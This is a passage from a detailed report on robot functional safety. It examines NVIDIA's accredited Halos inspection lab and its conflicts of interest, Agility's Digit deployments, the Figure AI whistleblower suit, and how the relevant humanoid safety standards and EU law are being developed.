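|---|---|
| 2 January 2025 | ANAB grants the accreditation |
| 6 June 2025 | ANAB extends the scope to industrial, robotic and farm uses |
| 27 March 2026 | ISO/IEC 17020:2026 replaces the 2012 edition |
| 22 June 2026 | ANAB and ANSI publicise the accreditation as NVIDIA launches Halos for Robotics |
| 2 January 2027 | NVIDIA's certificate expires |
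| 27 March 2029 | All accreditations to the 2012 edition lapse |

ANAB had accredited the lab nearly 18 months before the June 2026 announcements and had extended the accreditation to robots a year before them. The announcements' headlines say that ANAB "accredits" the lab, which makes the decision sound new. ANAB does not appear to have published a newer scope or a renewal by early December 2026, four weeks before the certificate expires, but a renewal could still come in time. A firm planning a spring inspection should check ANAB's directory before it pays.

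NVIDIA might renew under either edition of ISO/IEC 17020. Accreditors agreed internationally on a final transition deadline of March 2029, according to *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 17020:2026* from UKAS, the British accreditation body. ANAB (2026) promised in April that guidance on its own timetable would follow.

The new edition replaces the three types of inspection body with two, Type A and "Type non-A", as European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* explains. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), by the Australian accreditation body NATA, shows that the conditions for Type non-A closely follow the old ones for Type C, but the whole company, rather than the inspection body, now has to provide the safeguards. Permission for an exception to the same-person rule can now come from the requirements of an inspection scheme, whereas the old edition required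 a regulation. That could weaken the rule, depending on who writes the scheme.

NVIDIA would still not qualify as Type A under the new edition, which also excludes companies that make or supply items that compete with the ones they inspect. But buyers will learn less from the new label, because "Type non-A" covers both a supplier that inspects its customers' products and a department that serves only its own company.

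Two other changes should help outsiders. Inspection bodies must now publish a description of how they handle complaints and appeals, which they previously had to provide only on request. If they discover that an inspection was done badly, they must also assess the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, notify the client and recall the work. If NVIDIA found a mistake in one of its IGX checklists, for example, it would have to assess how the mistake affected its earlier robot inspections.

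### "Independent" and "impartial"

The announcements use these words for different things.

| Wording | Source | What it describes | Fit with the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Independent verification" | ANSI and ANAB, June 2026 | ANAB's assessment of the lab | Good |
| "Competent and impartial processes" | ANSI and ANAB, June 2026 | How someone should evaluate safety claims | Good, as a statement about procedures |
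| "Independent assurance" | ANSI and ANAB, June 2026 | The general benefit of the accreditation | Unclear |
| "Rigorous, independent evaluation" | Mariani, June 2025 | The lab's inspection of partners' products | Poor |
| "Independent inspection" | NVIDIA's website | The lab's inspection of partners' products | Poor |

ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) accurately calls the accreditation an independent check on the lab, because ANAB is independent of NVIDIA. But Mariani's phrase applies to the lab, which is part of NVIDIA. Neither ANSI's announcement nor ANAB's parallel one (2026) mentions that the lab is a second-party body.

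ISO/IEC 17020 uses its three types of inspection body as a measure of independence, and NVIDIA's lab is not in the type reserved for third parties. NVIDIA can still defend the word "independent" from the standard's wording, which defines impartiality as the "presence of objectivity" and lists "independence" among the words that help to convey it. An inspector at NVIDIA can be objective about a customer's robot, and in that loose sense independent. But most readers of a press release will take "independent" to mean that the inspector does not work for the company selling the parts.

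ANSI's text also repeats NVIDIA's description of Halos for Robotics as the industry's first comprehensive functional safety system for robotics. ANAB's version omits that description. The accreditation covers the lab, so it does not support claims about the product.

### What accreditation does attest

ANAB attests on the certificate that the lab has the technical competence and management system needed to deliver valid inspection results consistently. Accreditation requires the lab to define what its inspectors must know, train them alongside experienced colleagues, and monitor their work. The lab may not pay them in a way that influences results. It must keep looking for threats to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them. Only people who took no part in an inspection may decide an appeal against it.

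Many young robot firms have no comparable system for reviewing their own safety work. For them, an accredited inspection is much better than an informal opinion from a supplier's sales engineer.

ANAB has not judged whether any robot is safe, and its certificate doesn't establish that NVIDIA's IGX requirements are complete. ANAB also could not require NVIDIA to publish its reports, because ILAC tells accreditors not to add to or subtract from the standard's requirements. NVIDIA says that 80 countries recognise ANAB and that an "international treaty" helps accredited bodies' certificates gain acceptance abroad, whereas ILAC describes a mutual recognition arrangement among accreditation bodies. That arrangement makes NVIDIA's accreditation easier to use in other countries, but the lab is still a second-party body there.

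### The conflict of interest

NVIDIA writes the requirements, sells the parts and inspects how customers have integrated them, which is a conflict of interest even if inspection is voluntary. 钛媒体's *机器人进工厂，先过英伟达这一关*, a Chinese commentary on the launch, called this arrangement the robot era's first toll gate, and Liang also treated certification as a way for NVIDIA to control access to the market. ANAB's records contain no requirement that a robot maker use the lab before approaching a certifier, so the toll gate comparison goes too far.

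The conflict of interest would be greatest when the fault was NVIDIA's. Suppose a customer's design relies on the safety island to take faulty memory out of use, a feature that did not work in NVIDIA's 2026 production release of IGX OS. An inspector could record this as an open point for the customer, who would then have to work around it. An outside inspector would be more likely to report a weakness in the platform and warn other customers. NVIDIA's inspector might do the same, but would be criticising their employer's product in a document that the customer may show to others.

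Bias could also enter through the inspection criteria, before any inspection starts. If the application note doesn't require inspectors to consider whether a separate safety controller from another company would be better than the island, even honest inspectors who follow the note will all leave out that comparison. The two conditions for Type C don't prevent this, because they cover who does the inspecting, not who writes the criteria.

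When a robot goes on to full certification, outside certifiers make the final decision. This is a convincing safeguard if they check NVIDIA's findings for themselves, but it doesn't protect the buyer of a robot whose maker stopped at "Halos Certified". GGBA, an agency that promotes investment in western Switzerland, reported that CertX, SGS, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions and exida recognise the lab as part of their certification process. These companies have reputations to protect, and a lab that sent them poor reports would soon lose its value.

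How much of the lab's work the certifiers recheck is unclear. Automotive World reported that CertX recognises the lab's inspection reports, which could mean that CertX accepts their conclusions or only that it treats the reports as evidence. Robot makers are attracted by the saving in time and cost, which depends partly on certifiers not repeating the lab's work. The certifiers also gain business from the arrangement. CertX belongs to SGS, which presented its expanded services for AI and autonomous systems as building on participation in the lab's programme (SGS, 2026). This is a reason to want the certifiers' findings made public, though it doesn't make SGS unreliable, since certifiers always depend on fees from industry.

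NVIDIA can also point out that second-party inspection is ordinary. Carmakers routinely audit their brake suppliers, and they have a strong motive to be strict because they are the buyers and will have to live with any defect they miss. With robots, NVIDIA is the supplier and inspects its own customer, so failing that customer could delay sales of NVIDIA's computers. NVIDIA's incentive is closer to a carmaker's when the lab inspects a sensor that will work alongside NVIDIA's parts, because a bad sensor would make NVIDIA's system look bad. An injury caused by a badly integrated robot would also harm NVIDIA's reputation, though less directly than a defective brake harms a carmaker.

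The best argument for the lab is that NVIDIA knows its parts better than anyone. It knows which self-tests disturb which circuits, what each error code means and which mistakes earlier customers made. An outside inspector would need months to learn this and would still depend on NVIDIA's documents. NVIDIA is probably the right inspector to check, for example, whether a customer has connected the error pin correctly. It has no such advantage in judging whether a 60 kg robot can kneel safely with a full crate, because that depends on the legs, the load and the floor.

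### What data would settle the matter

There appear to be no public figures on how many robots the lab has inspected or how many have failed. A failure rate would help but would be hard to interpret alone. The lab gives firms the checklists in advance and lets them resolve open points between audits, so nearly every firm that persists might pass, even with strict inspectors. The number and seriousness of the open points would be more informative, because a lab that typically found a dozen serious problems in a first audit would clearly be doing useful work.

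Outside certifiers hold a better test, because they see the products after NVIDIA has passed them. They could publish how often they then found a serious problem in an area that the lab had inspected. The numbers would have to be fairly large. If they found none in 20 robots, the 95% upper limit on the rate, by the method used earlier for failure-free trials, would be:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 14%

A document review is also easy to repeat. An outside team could inspect the same files without seeing NVIDIA's findings, and the overlap between the two lists would indicate how much both had missed. Suppose NVIDIA's inspectors find 40 problems, the outside team finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The outside team has confirmed 28 of its 35 problems, or 80%, as ones that NVIDIA also caught. If NVIDIA catches 80% of all problems, then:

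estimated total: 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50

found by at least one team: 40 + 35 − 28 = 47

missed by both: 50 − 47 = 3

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently. If both used NVIDIA's checklist, they would tend to find and miss the same problems, and the true total would be higher than 50. The outside team should therefore start from IEC 61508 and the robot's own hazards.

Accident records would be the most direct evidence, but comparing inspected robots with uninspected ones could mislead because careful firms are more likely to ask for an inspection.

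Published reports would help sooner than any of these statistics. NVIDIA could require clients to agree in their contracts to a short public summary as a condition of using the "Halos Certified" label. ISO/IEC 17020 already suggests some of the contents, including what the inspectors left out of the original scope of work. For a humanoid, the summary would need the software versions, the edition of the application note, and a statement of whether anyone had examined what happens when the robot falls.

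## What deployments and adoption show

Inspection matters most for robots that are about to work among people. Among humanoids with Halos parts, Agility Robotics' Digit is the closest to that point. Agility has rented robots to customers since 2024 and listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, so more public information exists about its robots than about those of most competitors.

### Where Digit works, and behind what

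At a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). GeekWire lists three other current users: the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada and the online retailer Mercado Libre.

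Amazon's position is less clear. In its launch statement, NVIDIA listed Amazon first among the customers that Agility's humanoids were working for. That same week, an Agility spokesperson told GeekWire that the company had "completed multiple pilots" with Amazon and hoped to work with it again once the next version of Digit was released.

The deployments are small. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) cites Agility's stock-market filing, which lists nine customer sites, more than 65,000 operating hours, and $1.8 million in sales for 2025. Agility plans to rent out its next model for about $102,000 a year. At that price, $1.8 million would rent about 18 robots for a year, though the current model may cost less.

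All of these robots work behind physical barriers. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Claims Journal, 2026). If those dimensions are in feet, the 150 enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

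Agility Robotics added safety equipment to Digit before Halos for Robotics existed. In 2025 it announced emergency stop buttons on the robot and on a wireless pendant, along with the onboard safety controller and category 1 stop. According to The Robot Report, the controller's functions meet PL d, the level that industrial robots typically need for their most serious risks. But none of this equipment detects people. The barrier keeps them away from Digit, so the robot can be safe in its enclosure even if it doesn't detect a worker two metres away.

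### What Digit 5 has to detect

On 15 September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, designed to work without an enclosure. Its goal is "cooperative safety", meaning the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them, which is less ambitious than having it hand someone a tool.

*Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) describes lights and sounds that warn people, AI that spots them and triggers a stop or an evasive movement, and an independent safety controller behind both. Claims Journal reported that Digit may also sit down to avoid a collision.

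The detection system therefore has to find everyone nearby, including a person half hidden by the tote Digit is carrying, and judge how far away they are. It has to do so early enough for the robot to reach a stable posture. Suppose detection takes half a second and sitting down takes two and a half. These times are assumptions, since Agility's real ones are not public. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers this distance in the meantime:

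1.6 × (0.5 + 2.5) = 4.8 m

Digit would have to recognise the person from nearly five metres away, and from further if it was walking towards them. If someone steps out from behind a rack three metres away, it has less than two seconds to respond. The robot therefore needs a quicker response, which may be less stable, or it has to slow down at every blind corner.

Sensors in the building could help with the blind corner. FORT Robotics will supply systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors, along with a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*. The pendant helps only if the manager sees the danger, which is hard when a robot is behind a rack and impractical when 500 robots are spread across a site.

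### Which parts come from NVIDIA

Agility is adopting less of Halos than the phrase "built with Halos" might suggest.

| Part of Digit 5's protection | Who provides it |
|---|---|
| Computer that runs human detection | NVIDIA (IGX Thor) |
| Base software for safety functions | NVIDIA (Halos Core) |
| AI that detects people | Agility |
| Stopping, sitting and evasive movements | Agility |
| Warning lights and sounds | Agility |
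| Independent safety controller | Supplier not public; earlier Digits already had one |
| Stop pendant and sensing from the building | FORT Robotics |
| Inspection before final certification | NVIDIA's lab, with Agility |

The first two rows follow the launch statement, in which NVIDIA says that IGX Thor and Halos Core go into Agility's "proprietary safe human detection system". In its technical article, NVIDIA instead names Halos OS, a larger package that also covers camera-based safety in buildings. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* that the Halos software includes algorithms that help robots avoid hazards. The accounts of Digit 5 attribute the person detector to Agility, although a reader could conclude that NVIDIA supplies it.

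It is also unclear how many NVIDIA computers Digit 5 carries. Agility Robotics wrote earlier that Digit's main onboard computer was moving towards Jetson Thor, and Deutscher reports only that "some of its software" runs on IGX Thor. Two computers would keep person detection running if the one that plans movements crashed, whereas with a single computer Agility would depend on the partitions inside the chip for that protection.

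If FORT, also a Halos partner, uses NVIDIA's camera-based design for Digit, the sensing systems in the building and on the robot could share some weaknesses that the pendant would not have, such as those from similar training data.

Agility is a poor test of whether NVIDIA can make up for a robot maker's lack of safety practice, because Agility already has experience of its own. The company has more than 300 employees, according to its chairman, Damion Shelton (Shelton (2026), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*), and it had learned from its own robots' falls before it adopted NVIDIA's parts. It also helps to write ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for robots that balance, and ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI in safety functions. For ISO/IEC TS 22440, Agility wants makers to measure how often their safety AI fails and to keep checking after delivery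 whether its accuracy has drifted. A start-up that bought the same computer and software would have only what is listed in the first two rows of the table.

### Whether any Digit is certified or working in the open

As of early December 2026, no Digit appears to have earned a safety certificate using Halos, and no customer appears to have a Digit working among people without separation. Digit 5 has not reached customers yet.

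| Step | Digit's status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agility announces that it will use Halos parts | Done, June 2026 |
| Agility takes part in NVIDIA's inspection lab | Announced, June 2026 |
| Digit 5 passes the lab's inspection | No announcement found |
| An outside body certifies Digit 5 | No announcement found |
| First customers receive Digit 5 | Planned for the first half of 2027 |
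| General sale | Planned for later in 2027 |

The Digits in warehouses today are the earlier model and work in enclosures. But under the words "Where Halos for robotics is working today", NVIDIA's website presents Digit as a deployment in which IGX and Halos Core help to manage the space around the robot "as it navigates warehouse environments around people". That describes what Digit 5 is meant to do.

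Agility received some kind of approval in 2025. Deploid's *Agility Robotics* lists a Humanoids Daily headline from that November about an "OSHA-Recognized Safety Approval" (OSHA is the US workplace safety agency). The approval came seven months before NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, so it cannot count as a certification of Agility and Halos together.

Agility has pushed back the date for a barrier-free version of its Digit humanoid. In November 2024, chief executive Peggy Johnson was "confident" that the company would deliver a safe humanoid within 24 months (Agility Robotics, 2024). She later aimed for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*, and the plan is now for later that year.

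The money at stake is considerable. Agility cites more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, and some reports attribute them to customers across several industries. But GeekWire found in the fine print that the figure comes from one unnamed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots, and that it depends on Agility reaching certain milestones. The sum matches the planned rent:

1,000 robots × $8,500 a month × 36 months = $306 million

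It isn't clear whether safety certification is one of the milestones. If it is, the contract gives Agility a stronger reason to finish certification than anything NVIDIA can offer.

### Who else has adopted Halos

NVIDIA said in June that its inspection lab included more than 40 companies, among them manufacturers, certification bodies and safety vendors. It did not say how many make humanoids. Prather and Keller counted over 120 companies developing humanoids, so the lab would include only about a third of them even if all its members were humanoid developers. The real share must be far lower, because the lab began with car-industry partners and its members include certifiers and parts makers, such as the sensor firm Hesai.

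The named partners of Halos for Robotics, who are not necessarily lab members, give a better idea of who has signed up.

| What they contribute | Partners named at the June 2026 launch |
|---|---|
| A humanoid | Agility |
| Safety applications for industrial sites | FORT Robotics, Inventec, KION Group, Lyte AI, Neurealm |
| Operating systems and safety communication | Acontis, FreeRTOS, QNX |
| Industrial computers | Advantech, NexCobot |
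| Chips and sensors | Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics, Texas Instruments |

Only one of the 15 companies is included as a humanoid maker. Most of the others sell things a humanoid maker could buy, so a firm that chooses IGX Thor can get a compatible board or protocol stack without commissioning one. Their involvement shows that suppliers expect demand, but not that robot makers have changed how they work.

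Readers can also learn little about products from the number of members, since a firm can join before the lab has inspected anything. It would be more useful to count the humanoid models that have passed inspection and gone on to outside certification, but as far as public announcements show, there are none.

Jetson Thor and GR00T have almost certainly spread further, because firms can use them without inspection or approval, but this also makes their users hard for anyone outside NVIDIA to count. NVIDIA has demonstrated GR00T on a Fourier GR-1 and a Unitree G1, which does not show that either company ships its robots with GR00T, since any laboratory can buy a robot and load a model onto it. Agility belongs to both groups, since it had early access to Jetson Thor and then chose IGX Thor for human detection.

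Price may keep others from following. Shelton told the Senate in March 2026 that a Chinese humanoid was on sale in the US for less than $20,000. One IGX module would cost more than a quarter of that, but less than 3% of the $200,000 that Agility plans to charge for a Digit 5. Most humanoids may be closer to the lower price, since the headline of another article by Koetsier, from autumn 2026, puts China's share of the market at 95%. If that is roughly right, most new humanoids would lack Halos even if every American maker adopted it.

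### Safety programmes of the makers' own

A maker can have a serious safety programme without Halos, as Agility did. Shelton also named Boston Dynamics, maker of the Atlas humanoid, as a partner in developing standards for workplace robots. Figure AI, a Californian maker valued at $39 billion in 2025, employed a head of product safety and had a written safety plan, though both are now the subject of a lawsuit.

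It is unclear how many of the remaining hundred or more firms have anything comparable. A firm with good engineers may announce nothing, and an announced programme may amount to one person. Participation in a standards committee is somewhat better evidence because it takes staff time and exposes a firm's methods to rivals, but it doesn't establish that the firm's robots follow the draft standard.

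### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, and that it had dismissed several of his earlier proposals because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)).

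Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to "fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). *Figure AI faces whistleblower lawsuit alleging dangerous robots and retaliatory firing* (Particle News) also reports allegations that a malfunctioning robot left a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety roadmap and weakened it after a major funding round.

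These are allegations in a complaint, not court findings. The status of the case as of December 2026 is also unclear. No ruling or settlement seems to have made the news, but employment suits often end without publicity, so the case may already be over.

Even if true, the skull claim would not by itself show that Figure was careless, because a humanoid that can lift heavy loads may well be able to break bones. Safety depends on whether anything reliably limits its speed and force near people. The refrigerator door incident is more worrying in that respect because the robot allegedly malfunctioned and hit the door hard when nobody had asked it to.

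Halos for Robotics did not exist when the alleged events took place, but a function like those it offers might have helped in the door incident. If Figure had programmed a limit on arm speed or motor torque to run on a safety island, the limit could have held while the main software malfunctioned, unless the fault was in the motor drive itself. Halos could not have helped with the safety roadmap, because a company that drops a safety plan can also leave a safety island unprogrammed. NVIDIA had invested in Figure by early 2024, so close ties to the supplier do not rule out a dispute like this one.

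### Other incidents and weaknesses

The remaining evidence is thinner and comes largely from Agility Robotics, which has an interest in how its competitors look. Agility describes demonstrations in which robots "accidentally bump into or even strike a person", with children among the bystanders, and blames makers who have not put safety first. It does not identify any robot, date or injury. Shelton's testimony cites two papers by security researchers on a Chinese humanoid that an attacker could take over remotely and that continuously sent operating data to a distant server.

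| Case | What kind of evidence | Would a Halos function have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Early Digit fell when it lost contact with its external controller | Agility's own admission | Partly: it could detect the lost connection, but the maker has to design the controlled stop |
| Robots struck people in demonstrations | General statement by a competitor | Possibly, if the maker had added person detection and a tested response |
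| Figure robot gashed a refrigerator door | Allegation in a lawsuit | Possibly, with a speed or torque limit that the maker wrote |
| Figure weakened its safety roadmap | Allegation in a lawsuit | No |
| Attackers could take over a humanoid remotely | Researchers' finding, as Shelton describes it | Partly: a limit on the safety island could restrain a hijacked robot if the attacker could not reach the island |

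In every case where Halos might have helped, the robot's maker would first have had to write the limit, train the detector or design the stop.

### Why nobody can compare injury rates

There is no injury rate for humanoids with Halos, because none appears to be in customers' hands. There is no good rate without it either. Digit's 65,000 hours are the obvious place to start, but the figure comes without a count of injuries or near misses. Suppose there were no injuries at all. By the 3/n rule used earlier for failure-free tests, the 95% upper limit would be one injury per 21,700 hours. Agility plans to deploy around 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027:

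800 robots × 20 hours a day = 16,000 robot-hours a day

At that upper limit, the fleet could injure about three people every four days. Nobody expects such a rate, but 65,000 hours are too few to rule it out, and the robots worked those hours in enclosures. Once Digit 5 is at work, the full fleet could provide useful evidence quickly, since it would pass 65,000 hours in just over four days and three million in about six months.

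It would still be easy to misread. Digit 5 differs from its predecessor in its legs, sensors, strength and tasks as well as its computer, so a change in injuries could have several causes. Exposure will also change. Imagine that a person comes within reach of an enclosed Digit for one minute a day, during maintenance, and within reach of an open one for five hours. If the new safety system cut the risk per minute by 90%, the injuries per robot would still rise:

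300 times the exposure × 0.1 of the risk = 30 times as many injuries

A journalist who based a headline on that figure would blame Halos for a system that had worked well. It would be just as easy to give Halos too much credit, since a firm could adopt it, keep its robots in enclosures and report an excellent safety record.

Shelton told the senators that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". For Digit 5, Agility could start by publishing how many hours its robots spend within reach of people and how often they stop, or fail to stop, for someone.

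## Whether a supplier can set safety practice through standards, law and the market

No law appears to require Agility to publish such figures. If most humanoid makers published them anyway, doing so would be de facto practice, which can bind a firm almost as tightly as a rule because customers, insurers and courts come to expect it. NVIDIA could turn its own way of working into such an expectation by four routes.

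| Route | How it could spread NVIDIA's practice | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable assessed parts | Makers build their safety argument around NVIDIA's parts and the assumptions that come with them | The maker still designs the robot's own safety functions |
| Default tools | Makers keep the settings and pass marks in NVIDIA's examples | Any firm can change them |
| Recognition by certifiers | Makers use NVIDIA's inspection because certifiers accept its reports | Certifiers also accept other evidence |
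| Seats on standards committees | NVIDIA's staff help to write rules for every supplier | National standards bodies vote on the result |

By default, NVIDIA's camera-based design accepts events up to one second old, and its test reporter treats a 95% detection rate as healthy. NVIDIA tells customers to choose their own limits, but if thirty small firms deploy the design unchanged, these defaults will become industry norms without any committee having debated them.

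Committee work is the only way NVIDIA can influence firms that buy nothing from it. This work matters more when more of the rules are still unwritten, and most of the rules for humanoids have yet to be written.

### The standards in December 2026

| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their integration | Published |
| IEC 61508, edition 3 | Functional safety in general | Final vote on parts 1 and 2 closed on 13 November 2026, no result listed |
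| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in and around safety functions | Comments on the draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482, edition 2 | Service robots | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 |

A maker of industrial humanoids can already apply ISO 10218. Part 2 of that standard now includes the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066, according to *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards* on the anonymous website Humanoid Liability. But according to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address "the risks associated with mobility", and the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines. An engineer can therefore use ISO 10218 to decide how hard a humanoid's arm may press on a worker, but the standard does not cover how the robot should fall.

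ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. But ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home. It also leaves out the hazards of dangerous loads, such as acids and bases, so a humanoid could meet the standard in full and still leave a cup of bleach where people eat.

NVIDIA has an opening to influence safety practice before the standard for how humanoids balance is finished. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company taking part in the work, describes a three-year schedule that began in July 2025. If the committee keeps to it, the standard will be ready in mid-2028. Agility plans to put Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work without an enclosure, on general sale in 2027, so it could be in many warehouses before then. Until the standard is ready, makers and certifiers will have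 to agree on something else, and NVIDIA is well placed to provide it because it has documents, examples and an inspection lab.

The revised IEC 61508 clarifies the place of AI within the standard's scope but refers readers to outside guidance for most of the detail, according to the list of changes for part 1 (IEC, 2026). For a firm without safety staff, the more important changes are the more detailed requirements for people's competence and the new requirements for the independence of those who check safety work. Buying an IGX computer won't give a start-up's engineers that competence. The 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates experts to the British committee, expects the new edition to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

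Most of the detail on AI will be in ISO/IEC TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, names three uses that part 1 covers. The first is AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that detects people so that the robot can stop. The second is a conventional safety function that restrains an AI system, such as a fixed speed limit on an arm that GR00T controls. The third is AI that helps engineers design or check a safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) only described material that the specification will turn into requirements. A separate part for worked examples may prove the most influential, since a small firm is likely to copy an example that resembles its robot.

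### What NVIDIA's committee seats amount to

In its technical article on Halos, NVIDIA claims the "convenorship of IEC 61508" and of ISO/IEC TS 22440. A convenor runs the meetings of the experts who draft a standard. NVIDIA's biography of Riccardo Mariani, its head of industry safety, describes a smaller role in IEC 61508, as co-convenor of the team for parts 1 and 2.

That team's remit is wider than its short name suggests. DIN's *Maintenance of IEC 61508-1, -2, -4, -5,-6 and 7* lists six of the standard's seven main parts, leaving out part 3, which covers software. NVIDIA therefore helps to lead most of the revision, but not the part that applies most directly to Halos Core.

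The claim about ISO/IEC TS 22440 is better supported. According to the biography, Mariani leads both the project and the joint working group responsible for functional safety and AI. For ISO 25785-1, NVIDIA claims only an "active contribution". It also says it leads IEC ad hoc group 30 but doesn't explain what the group does. All of these roles are NVIDIA's own claims. The biography is undated and describes a January 2024 report as "recently published", so some of the roles may have changed.

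A convenor cannot decide what a standard requires. National bodies nominate the working group's experts, and Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* reports that 40 to 50 experts attended one meeting in Barcelona. The draft then goes to the national bodies, which have one vote each. It needs 75% of the votes cast, according to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2026), so if 40 countries voted, it would need 30 votes. NVIDIA has no vote, and even if its employees persuaded the committees of five countries, those five votes could neither pass nor block a draft.

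These rules limit NVIDIA's control over the final text much more than its influence on the first draft. Most national committees vote on wording written by a few dozen people, who tend to work for companies that can afford to send them. NVIDIA also learns early what a standard is likely to require and can design its next chip to match.

The IEC has moved the semiconductor material in IEC 61508 to a new part, IEC 61508-2-1, including an annex that in the 2010 edition covered chips whose duplicate circuits share one piece of silicon. NVIDIA's safety island shares a chip with the processors it monitors, so stricter rules on such chips could cost the company money. Nothing public indicates that NVIDIA has influenced the text in its favour, and a committee without chip engineers would write poor rules for chips. But Mariani helps to write the standards, directs NVIDIA's safety strategy and is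 the listed contact for the lab that inspects its customers. A committee could manage this concentration of roles by publishing who proposed each change.

### Mobileye's rule for safe distances

A chip supplier in the car industry has already offered its own safety model to everyone. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of chips and cameras for driver assistance, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Mobileye wanted a precise way to tell whether a self-driving car had behaved safely, because proving safety by counting crashes would take too many miles of driving to be practical.

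Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can (b_max) while the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes only moderately (b_min). If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

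With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 and 8 m/s²:

d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls by 20 metres, to about 36 metres. The formula doesn't determine which assumptions to use, and because one of them can change the distance this much, choosing them is most of the safety decision.

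NVIDIA presented a rival model, the Safety Force Field, in March 2019. It gives each road user a safety procedure, such as braking hard, and works out where and when the road user would be while carrying it out. If these places and times overlap for two road users, they may collide even if both carry out their procedures, so a car has to act before the overlap occurs. NVIDIA stressed that its model handled steering and braking together. Mobileye and its then owner, Intel, accused NVIDIA of copying RSS, which NVIDIA denied.

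Neither model became the standard. Intel chaired an IEEE working group and offered RSS as a starting point. Other companies joined, including the self-driving car developer Waymo. The project's original title referred to a formal model of safe decisions, but the standard that IEEE published in 2022, IEEE 2846, is about the assumptions in such models. It lists what a developer has to consider about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how quickly a pedestrian might move. Developers still choose the numbers and the model.

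Mobileye had won agreement on which assumptions companies should address, but its competitors could still address them differently. That was still an achievement, because a regulator can now ask two companies for the same list of assumptions and compare them. The outcome also depended on who took part. In China, an industry alliance adopted a standard much closer to RSS, which took effect in 2020.

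If Halos follows the same path, a committee would probably discard whatever is specific to NVIDIA's chip and keep a list of assumptions that any humanoid maker has to state. The list might include how fast a person approaches, how far they can reach, how slippery the floor is, and how long the robot takes to reach a stable posture. Most of the calculations for the forklift and Digit in earlier sections depended on numbers like these, which their makers have not published.

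NVIDIA may face less correction than Mobileye did, for two reasons. Mobileye published its formulas, so rivals could criticize them in detail, whereas NVIDIA's fullest guidance on using IGX safely is confidential. Mobileye also faced large carmakers and technology firms with their own safety departments. Many humanoid start-ups have nobody to send to a standards committee, so an NVIDIA proposal could pass with fewer informed objections.

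### What EU law leaves with the robot maker

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The firm that sells a robot under its own name is the manufacturer. That firm, not NVIDIA, has to assess the risks, compile the technical file, sign the declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark, though NVIDIA's documents can fill many pages of the file.

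Customers can take on duties too. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that the regulation will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. A warehouse that retrained its humanoid to carry glass panels instead of plastic crates could take on a manufacturer's obligations for it if the change was substantial.

Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside assessor for six categories. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Whether this covers a humanoid's person detector depends on what "self-evolving" means.

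On a narrow reading, a system evolves only if it keeps learning after delivery. A person detector would fall outside the category, because engineers normally train it and freeze it before shipping. Cristal Standards (2025) defends a broader reading, in which the evolution happens during training and appears later in the machine's behaviour. On that reading, most learned safety components would need an outside assessor.

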